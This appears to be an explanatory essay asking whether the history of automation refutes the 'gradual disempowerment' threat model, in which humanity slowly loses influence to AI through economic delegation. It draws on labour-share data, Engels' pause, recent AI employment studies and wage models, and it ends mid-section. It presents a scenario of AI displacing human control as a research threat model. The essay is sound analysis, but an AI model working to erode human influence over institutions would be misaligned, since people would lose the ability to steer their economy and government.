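# Does the history of automation refute the gradual disempowerment argument?

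## The argument and the objection from past automation

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI) without a machine rebellion or anyone seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work and decisions to AI a little at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, until people had little influence left over the economy, culture or the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case at length and argues that the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

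A common reply comes from economic history. Machines have been taking over human work since the first textile mills. Many people expected ruin, yet new jobs appeared, incomes rose in the long run, and nobody lost the right to vote because a machine took over their work. Whether this history refutes the argument depends on what the argument claims and what the history covers.

### How institutions could drift away from people

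Markets and governments mostly deliver things that people want. Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it does this, without claiming that any existing system is just or satisfies everyone. They attribute alignment to two mechanisms. The first is explicit control, which people exercise by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting companies. The second is implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they cannot run without human work and thought.

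Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas, most of them looking after their own interests, bring it to the customer, who can pay for it mainly because she also does work that somebody needs. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. Such an economy caters to human wants without anyone having to intend it. Kulveit and colleagues think this mechanism matters more than the explicit one and is harder to notice, since "we have never seen its absence".

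General AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people do, including newly invented ones, would remove the need for human work. Several pressures favor replacing people with AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for human workers, but have few such obligations for software. Once students and firms expect a skill to lose its value, they stop investing in it, which hastens the replacement they expected. Explicit human control would also weaken, because a strike hardly threatens a company that can run without the strikers, and consumers without wages have few purchases to withhold.

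A similar argument applies to culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a creed that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them. That limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems came to write, select and even consume much of culture. States also depend on people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI could take over all of these roles.

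Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If a government taxed the profits of AI and paid everybody an income, for instance, they say it would support its citizens without depending on their taxes, so people would lose political influence as well as economic influence. The influence institutions have on each other also doesn't inherently favour human interests. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people would have a similar motive and growing resources to do the same.

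All this is reasoning about incentives, illustrated with examples from history. Nobody has measured how much of today's alignment comes from the need for human work and how much comes from elections, law and habit. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against.

The end state could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even grow richer through investments or state payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people would be twice as well off, but their share of the economy would fall to a fiftieth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more productive and more widely heard than ever but remain marginal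 within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supplying people is no longer profitable.

### The objection in premises

Stated with some care, the objection from past automation runs:

1. Earlier automation destroyed many jobs, but it also created new work, and total employment did not shrink in the long run.
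2. Earlier automation did not disempower people.
3. AI resembles earlier automation in the respects that produced these results.
4. So AI will probably not disempower people, and the fear that it will is probably mistaken.

Premise 2, a claim about influence, does not follow from premise 1, a claim about jobs. People who argue from history usually defend only premise 1 and assume that premise 2 comes with it. On a Caribbean sugar estate, every enslaved adult had work, but none had a say in how the estate was run. A retired voter with savings has no job but keeps a good deal of influence. Relative disempowerment could occur in a society with full employment if wages were a small enough share of output and the important decisions were made elsewhere.

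Some people hold the influence claim but give up the jobs claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, including one it calls the replacement doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over much human work, in some versions nearly all of it, but still expect the economic order to survive, with people taking part "even if only as capital holders and consumers". The employment record is irrelevant to their position. They need some reason to think that owners and consumers who do no work can keep what they have.

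The jobs claim is still relevant, because if people remained necessary as workers, implicit alignment would survive and much of the case for gradual disempowerment would fail. Workers have leverage when an employer would pay a lot to keep their jobs filled. They have less when their jobs exist because a law requires them or because a rich patron enjoys human service. Employment statistics count both kinds of job alike, so high employment alone wouldn't show that people were still necessary.

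### The Luddites, and two fallacies

The Luddites come up in nearly every discussion of machines and jobs. They were skilled English textile workers who wanted decent wages and the old standards of their trade, though *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (2026) repeats the popular account that they "feared that machines would make human labor redundant". *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes them as "not inherently anti-technology" but certainly "anti-exploitation". In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire began to smash the knitting frames of employers who had cut their rates or who used the frames to make poor stockings with untrained workers. Unions were illegal, so they broke machines as a way to bargain. They wrote threatening letters in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, and the movement spread to the cloth finishers of Yorkshire and the weavers of Lancashire.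 The government sent troops, made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and hanged a number of them.

The Luddite fallacy is the supposed error of inferring lasting, economy-wide unemployment from the jobs that a machine destroys. The name is slightly unfair. The knitters could see what was happening to their own pay without a theory about the whole economy, and their grievance that employers could now do without their consent is closer to the influence claim than to the jobs claim.

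Economists usually trace the Luddite fallacy to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that the amount of work to be done is fixed. If it were fixed, every task done by a machine would be a task lost to a person. The cloth industry illustrates why the amount of work is not fixed.

Suppose 100 weavers each make 10 yards of cloth a week, and the cloth sells at 10 pence a yard. Ignoring the cost of yarn, all 10,000 pence goes to wages, so each weaver earns 100 pence. A new loom then lets one weaver make 40 yards a week. If customers still bought 1,000 yards, 25 weavers could supply them and the other 75 would lose their jobs. Displacement is this fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task that people did.

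But the cloth is cheaper to make. Suppose the price drops to 4 pence and customers now buy 2,000 yards, which keeps 50 weavers at work. Customers spend 8,000 pence on cloth instead of 10,000, and they can spend the 2,000 they save on shoes or beer, enough to pay 20 people at a weaver's wage. The mill takes in 8,000 pence and pays its weavers 5,000. The other 3,000 goes to loom builders, mechanics, coal merchants and the owner, and if they spend it all on other people's labour, it supports another 30 jobs. In this most favourable case, 100 people have work again and there is twice as much cloth.

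The mechanic's job did not exist before the power loom. Reinstatement is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Rehiring weavers to meet higher sales is different, because it adds more of an old task. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which builds on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes past displacement as "largely self-correcting" because new tasks and occupations offset the automation of old ones. It also warns that dismissed workers are customers too. If the 75 weavers can no longer afford cloth, the rise in sales may not happen.

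The totals balance only because all the money is eventually paid to people as wages. This was true while looms could weave but not repair looms or make shoes. But AI that replaces human thought in general might do both the old tasks and the new ones.

### Who makes the objection

Economists make this objection cautiously. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says that technology changes which kinds of labour are in demand without necessarily reducing the total, but leaves open whether AI will do the same. Investors and commentators tend to be bolder. In May 2026, David George, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (Fortune, 2026). He called the prediction of permanent mass unemployment "unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history", and the fear of a permanent underclass the lump-of-labour fallacy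 "with updated branding". Under the heading "Luddite Fails", he discussed tractors, electric motors and spreadsheets, each of which ended some jobs and, by his account, made room for more. His firm invests in AI and gains if the public and lawmakers are calm about it, which is a reason to check his examples but not to reject them.

George accepts that AI will eliminate some tasks and shrink some occupations, but he says that if this time is different, "the doomers have to make a much stronger case". He also thinks they must be assuming that the world has reached the limit of its demand for thinking, which he finds absurd. Some of them may assume this, but Kulveit and colleagues don't need to, because demand for thinking could grow without end and machines could meet the additional demand. Their paper therefore doesn't commit the lump-of-labour fallacy.

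The writer David Oks made a gentler case in a widely discussed essay of February 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss*. "We'll invent jobs because we can," he wrote, and he expected those jobs to fall somewhere between work and leisure. He argued that ever since the first farmers grew more than they ate, people have used their surplus to do things further and further removed from survival. This extends premise 1 over ten thousand years of history. It makes it plausible that people will find things to do, but it doesn't address who will own the surplus. People whose jobs exist because the owners can afford them will have little bargaining power if the owners change their minds.

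A month later, Oks drew back from the historical analogy in a follow-up, *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). He argued that bank tellers, the optimists' favourite example, kept their jobs for decades after the cash machine arrived but lost them when smartphone banking made branches unnecessary. He still expected little displacement as long as firms slot AI into jobs designed for people. But he wrote of firms designed around AI from the start that "at the limit, I don't quite know why humans have to be involved", and he advised against "leaning on the history of past technologies for comfort".

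Others rely more on premise 3. *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, an open letter from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says that AI affects jobs "like any other technology". In *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Polemic Paine (2026) recalls the Luddites and the economist John Maynard Keynes's worries in 1930, and observes that each time "the human race went off and found something else to do". The Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling a machine-learning conference that treating AI as a normal technology is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. This makes premise 3 a forecast that holds only until such a discontinuity occurs.

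Disagreement about jobs seems to come more from different forecasts and views of cause and effect than from different values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but disagreed largely about whether displacement would correct itself without help from policy. Of 120 conclusions about employment, 66 were optimistic and 36 pessimistic, while conclusions about existential risk were more often pessimistic (106) than optimistic (87). These figures come from a single podcast, which is a narrow sample.

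Most texts that appeal to past automation respond to the general fear of unemployment and never mention Kulveit and colleagues. That fear is widespread. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026) cites a poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Anyone who uses these texts against gradual disempowerment has to supply premise 2 from another source.

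Kulveit and colleagues ask, "Hasn't technological disruption usually improved aggregate human welfare?" They accept that it has, but reply that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed human participation to thrive, and that AI could end this need. The past would look roughly as it does whether technology never disempowers people or does so only when their work is no longer needed. Examples of machines that left human work in demand therefore cannot show which is true, however many there are. Cases in which demand for some people's work fell are better evidence, and the history of automation contains a number of them.

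## What employment and wage records show, from the mills to 2026

### New kinds of work since 1940

The strongest support for the jobs claim comes from an index of job titles kept by the US Census Bureau. People who fill in the census describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks match each answer to one of about 35,000 titles in the index. When the clerks keep meeting a description that fits none of them, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index up to 2018, by software and by hand, and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. For example, "software applications developer" did not count as new because the index already had "software developer".

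The additions to the index include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), wind turbine technician (2010) and sommelier (2010). Some people did these jobs before the index listed them. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in 1900 and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, four decades before the index added airplane designer. Many new titles came more from rising incomes and changing tastes than from any machine.

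Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't count the workers under each title. The estimate assumes that if 40% of an occupation's titles are new, 40% of its workers hold them. The 1940 census can be used to check this assumption. In that census, the number of workers in new titles rose less than one for one with the share of new titles, so 60% may be somewhat high. A new title can also be a new specialty in an old trade, such as an electrician who installs solar panels. Even so, much new work has appeared since 1940, and it would have been a serious mistake then to assume that the stock of jobs was fixed.

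The origin of the new work matters more for the objection than its amount. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the workers' tasks, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produced. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counted as automation of mail handlers' work, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation because it gave nail technicians something more to sell. New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected. The results held when the researchers used only the variation in patents that stemmed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the results arose simply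 because growing occupations attracted more inventors.

So premise 1 of the objection needs amending. Automation destroyed jobs, and other inventions created them, often in the same occupations and at about the same time. We can't tell from the record why job creation should keep pace with job losses. An index of job titles also leaves out any new tasks that people didn't end up doing. Autor and colleagues think automation may well have created new tasks for machines too, but they have no way to measure them.

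The kind of work also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-wage factory and office jobs. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services.

### Slower reinstatement after 1987

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, tried to measure displacement and reinstatement. For each US industry, they estimated how much changes in wages and the cost of capital should have moved the labour share, which is the fraction of the industry's value added paid as wages. They attributed the rest of the movement to changes in which tasks people did. If an industry's labour share falls by 3% over five years and wages and capital costs explain 1%, the remaining 2% counts as displacement. If the share rises by more than they can explain, the surplus counts as reinstatement. They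 then added up the industries to get yearly rates for the private economy.

| Yearly change | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth in output per head | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth in total wages per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |

For forty years after the Second World War, the displacement of workers by automation and their reinstatement in new tasks almost exactly cancelled out. Over the next thirty years, reinstatement offset only half of displacement, leaving labour demand about 10% lower by the end than it would otherwise have been. In manufacturing, displacement ran at about 1.1% a year.

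The method can count other changes as automation. It assumes competitive markets, so if firms gained the power to charge higher markups, the resulting fall in the labour share would look like displacement. Moving work abroad has a similar effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimates against separate data and found that industries with more robots and more routine jobs had shifted against labour, while those with more new job titles had shifted towards it. Adjusting for offshoring and Chinese imports changed little. Their rates may also be too low, because if an industry automated some tasks and created others within the same five years, the method records only the net change.

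Slower reinstatement weakens the idea that displacement corrects itself, but it does not refute the jobs claim. Total wages per head kept growing, if slowly, and the United States did not run out of work. The correction was complete in the first period but only half complete in the second, which ended before ChatGPT was released. An earlier episode had gone much better. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in American agriculture fell from 33% to 17%. Industry was expanding at the time, and its labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo find nothing comparable after 1987.

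Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that incentives are to blame for the slower creation of new tasks for workers. The US tax code subsidises equipment and taxes employment, and large technology companies have built their businesses around small workforces. The two economists consider it less plausible that inventors have run out of ideas for productive new tasks that need people. If incentives are the cause, governments could encourage more such tasks by changing taxes and research funding. But the new tasks would then depend on people acting to bring them about, and could not be assumed to follow automation as a matter of course.

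The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, is more informative about gradual disempowerment than the unemployment rate. Kulveit and colleagues treat a labour share near 60% as a sign of how much the economy needs people. When too few new tasks for workers replace the automated ones, that share can fall for decades even while nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

### Engels' pause

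The British mills are the oldest and most disputed case. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the period was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

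Allen explains both phases with a single model. New machinery made capital scarce and profitable, so the share of income going to profits grew while the shares going to wages and rents fell. Factory owners saved and invested much of their profit. By the middle of the century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise along with output. In this account, investment brought about the recovery, which took about two generations.

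*Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer data and lowers the estimated growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 to about 38%. Estimates of real wage growth over the same years vary far more, from Allen's 12% to other historians' 35% and 46.5%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher estimates, so he keeps Allen's wage series, and he still finds a smaller gap between output and wage growth. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real wages by about 12%.

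His more important correction is to the labour share. Allen adjusted wages for the prices workers paid, which is the right way to measure living standards, but the division of income depends on wages relative to the prices of what workers produced. British manufactures, especially cotton cloth, were getting cheaper. Using output prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas in Allen's figures it falls to 44.4%. Profits still grew as a share of income, but by Crafts's reckoning at the expense of landlords. He concludes that economists who want an example of fast labour-saving technology sharply reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

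This dispute has entered the debate over AI. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published in December 2025 by the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the story of a fifty-year wait contested at best and blames "neo-Luddite, anti-corporate activists" for spreading it. Its better arguments, which resemble those of Crafts, are that output grew slowly, bad harvests and war debts held incomes down, and there was little new wealth for anyone to capture. It also suggests distrusting the idea because it carries Engels's name, but the name has no bearing on what weavers earned. ITIF is right that historians disagree. But on the series that Crafts uses, real wages rose 12% over fifty years, so most workers waited a long time for much higher pay, whoever received the profits.

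If output per worker really rose by only a little under 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830, the British economy had sixty years to adjust to a modest change. Its eventual success in adjusting to the mills is therefore weak evidence of how an economy would cope with a technology that spread through most occupations in ten years.

### Young workers and chatbots

The best American evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, divided them into fifths, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

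Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group of young workers is therefore 19% smaller than if it had grown as fast as the rest. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative fall of 13% after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. By the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap was 15% then and has since widened to 19%.

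Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has hardly moved. The losses are mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to do a task for them. Where they use it more as an aid, employment has held steady or risen. Young workers may be more affected because language models are good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. Older workers also have knowledge they picked up through practice.

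It is still unclear how much of this AI caused. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to about 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. With their full set of adjustments it is 8 points, small enough that chance could explain it. This might mean that something else has hurt graduates, or that graduate jobs are where AI does its damage. Employment in the two groups had also begun to diverge during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists write that they don't know whether the pattern will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse".

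In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about their actual use of AI for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The 25,000 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day and reported saving a lot of time.

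Humlum and Vestergaard also found the decline in young people's employment in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut junior staff more than other workplaces. This counts against AI as the cause but doesn't settle the question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparing firms this way can miss AI's effects on firms that don't use it. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it plans to buy AI next year, or because a competitor with AI has taken its customers, and the comparison would count it as unaffected. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

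Both studies find no large loss of jobs across the economy. The Danish study also found reinstatement at an early stage. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI, and the share was 17% where employers actively promoted it. The new tasks were drafting material with chatbots, checking the output and writing rules for chatbot use. Workers who changed occupation after adopting chatbots tended to move into better-paid ones, but too few had moved to raise average pay.

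### Call centres

The effect of language models should show up early in call centres, because staff there spend the day answering questions, often from a script. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Only the last eight of the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009 were lower than a year earlier.

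The Philippines seems to be an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry is still expanding, although entry-level openings are a worry. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in 40 billion US dollars. Those figures include information technology and office work as well as calls, so they aren't directly comparable with Revelio Labs' count. The world total could also fall while the Philippines gained, if companies in rich countries closed their own call centres and sent the calls that still needed a person to Manila.

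AI may even help offshore workers compete. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can hire across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Other experts told Fortune that the growth is happening because AI is not yet good enough to replace the staff, which is a less durable reason.

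A fall in employment is as hard to interpret as a rise. Jamaica's outsourcing sector lost a third of its jobs in two years and now has about 40,000. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026), the president of the industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of suitable workers. The industry has reasons to play down AI because it needs to reassure its clients, but the hurricane was also a real cause.

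Call center workers' longer-term prospects depend partly on demand. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that "there really is a lump of calls to answer". When cloth became cheaper, people bought more of it, but few customers will ring their bank more often just because calls cost the bank less. According to the essay, a human agent costs 2 to 10 dollars a call, while an AI agent will cost pennies. It says that automation had not yet happened on a large scale because the technology wasn't ready, and that some companies that dismissed their agents soon hired them back. The argument would commit the lump-of-labour fallacy only if it were extended to the whole economy, because banks will spend what they save on calls or pass it on to people who will.

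How much new demand this creates depends on how good the machines are. Acemoglu and Restrepo use automated customer service as an example of "so-so technologies", which replace workers but save so little that they create little demand elsewhere. By this reasoning, a mediocre phone menu is worse for workers as a whole than an excellent AI agent, provided that people still do some other work better than machines.

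### Records of partial automation

That proviso held throughout the period these records cover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that in earlier waves of innovation "the generality of human capability led to continued employment and rising real wages". A weaver could learn to mend looms, and a typist could learn to run an office, because people can learn almost anything and each machine did only a few things. General AI by definition lacks that limitation, so the pattern need not continue with it.

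Payroll data can test forecasts about the near future. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. American data showed no changes of that size by June 2026, though most of the five years remained. Such data reflect how employers have used the AI they have already installed, and lag behind the technology because firms take time to reorganise.

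Employment and wage records show much less about which new tasks will stay with people. Danish workers check what chatbots write because the chatbots of 2024 made mistakes that a person could catch. If later systems catch those mistakes more cheaply than people can, checking will be automated too, like the tasks it replaced. The survey that recorded this new task doesn't show how long it will last.

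## Economic models of machines that can do the new jobs too

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break the historical pattern. They argue that earlier technology either made people more efficient or took over particular tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. A calculator does the sums, but a person still has to understand the problem, choose the right sum and interpret the answer. AI systems can increasingly do all of that. A clerk who lost arithmetic to the calculator could concentrate on the reasoning around it, but that would offer no protection against a machine that could also do the reasoning better and more cheaply.

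They credit the idea to the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. In their slides for a Washington conference, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2018), Korinek and Stiglitz contrasted two camps. "Techno-pessimists" regard AI as the latest wave of automation, painful for some people but nothing special in the long run. "Techno-optimists" expect it to replace people in thinking, the "last bastion" of their advantage over machines. Korinek and Stiglitz added that AI was "clearly not there yet". The labels refer to optimism about the technology, so people who find the history of automation reassuring count as pessimists.

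The long history that Oks finds comforting is less reassuring if machines can do the new jobs too. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, and later from factories to services and offices. Each move took them towards work that depended more on thought. AI is now automating that kind of work, and it is hard to name what people would move to next. But few farmhands in 1800 could have described office work, so there may be a next kind of work that we can't yet name.

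None of this assumes a fixed amount of work. If the machines in the weaving example could also repair looms and make shoes, customers would still buy more cloth and shoes, but the money would go to the machines' owners.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Economists knew long before computers that machinery could harm workers as a class. David Ricardo at first believed that workers displaced by a machine would soon find other jobs, because their employer would still have his capital and would use it to hire people for other work. He withdrew this view in 1821, in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

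Ricardo's example is an employer who spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of his men to building a machine. The next year he still makes £2,000, but £7,500 of his capital is now in the machine, and he has only £5,500 left for wages, less than half of what he spent before. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

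Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery. He argued that new machines usually came in gradually, that cheaper goods would let employers save more and later hire more, and that a country that refused machines would drive its capital abroad. He wrote that capital that stayed at home would always create some demand for labour, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". General AI combined with capable robots would remove this need for human workers.

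Ricardo also imagined a farmer who employs a hundred men and gets a better return by feeding horses instead of fifty of them. The economist Nassau Senior made the point more generally in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), arguing that machinery seldom lowers wages but can do so if it consumes goods that workers would otherwise have consumed, and consumes more of them than it produces. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could begin this way, as data centres use land and electricity that people also need.

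### A moving frontier of automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) turned the argument about thinking machines into a model. They break all work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and marking problem sets. They rank these tasks by complexity, meaning roughly the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers needs almost no computing, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal, although most people find walking easier.

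In this scheme, every new job is a new combination of old tasks. Prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading and judging the result, and perhaps trying again, all of which people did before AI existed. If the scheme is right, an AI system that had mastered the old tasks could do a new job as soon as someone invented it. But this view of new jobs is an assumption, and the census index of job titles cannot test it because the index lists whole jobs, not the tasks within them.

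At any moment, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises as computing improves. Production needs the whole range of tasks, so plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

Wages depend on whether people or machines are scarcer. Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines. A machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, there are 20 machines for each of those tasks and only 2 workers for each of the others, so workers are scarce and well paid. When machines can do 90 tasks, there are about 11 machines for each automated task and 10 workers for each remaining one. At 91 tasks, workers are no longer scarcer than machines and earn no more than a machine, even though nine tasks still need a person.

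In Korinek and Suh's illustration with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise steeply until machines do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, back to their level before any automation. The illustration holds the number of machines fixed. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so owners build more of them, and labour becomes scarce again. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, which Korinek and Suh simulated in four scenarios.

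| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grow along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

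The business-as-usual scenario assumes that the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, so there are always some that machines cannot yet do. The two full-automation scenarios assume that a limit exists, on the grounds that a human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. A chart by Kulveit and colleagues follows this bounded case, with wages that rise at first and then collapse. Wages also rise at first in the unbounded case, so we would expect decades of rising pay in either case.

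With the figures used in the simulations, the "collapse" in wages is a fall to a little over a third of their starting level, not to zero. Output meanwhile grows by 18% a year, so there is no shortage of work.

Wages can collapse even if hard tasks never run out, because machines may take over the remaining tasks too quickly for investment to keep up. In the simulated economy, this happens when machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks a year. Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25. When they instead let AI speed up research, wages began to grow again, though labour's share of output kept falling. They did not model the two effects together, so it remains open which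 would be stronger.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), the Yale economist who estimated displacement and reinstatement with Acemoglu, studies what happens after AI can do all valuable work. He assumes that computers can replicate any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy, growing food and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, the arts and the work of judges might be supplementary.

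In this model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people. In either case, people earn at most what it would cost to have computers do the same work. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, but they stop rising with the size of the economy.

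The labour share therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or around 10²⁸ for all living brains together. Computers might one day reach 10⁵⁴. If pay follows computing power, nearly all income would go to the owners of computers.

Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before general AI. If a group of workers withdrew to a zone without AI and produced things as they used to, they would earn their old wages, so in a competitive market the wider economy must pay workers as a group at least that much. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is compatible with this result because the two models use different starting points. Restrepo compares the final state with an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh's wages also end up no lower than they would be without any automation, but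 they collapse from the higher level that workers reached while machines did some tasks and only people could do the others, which is roughly the situation of workers today.

The zone would also have to bid against the AI economy for land, energy and raw materials. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails when such resources are limited, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. Even if the proof holds, it applies only to workers as a group, and some could lose badly.

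The models make relative disempowerment look more likely than absolute disempowerment if AI can do everything. In Restrepo's model, people could all have jobs and be better paid than their grandparents while their share of the economy shrank to almost nothing. He observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas after general AI "we would not be missed". The economy would then have lost what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment.

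### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists reply that people will always have something to sell, even to a machine that is better at everything. The podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, compares this to people trading with ants. Humans are bigger and cleverer than ants, but their time is limited, so they might leave some jobs to ants if the two could trade.

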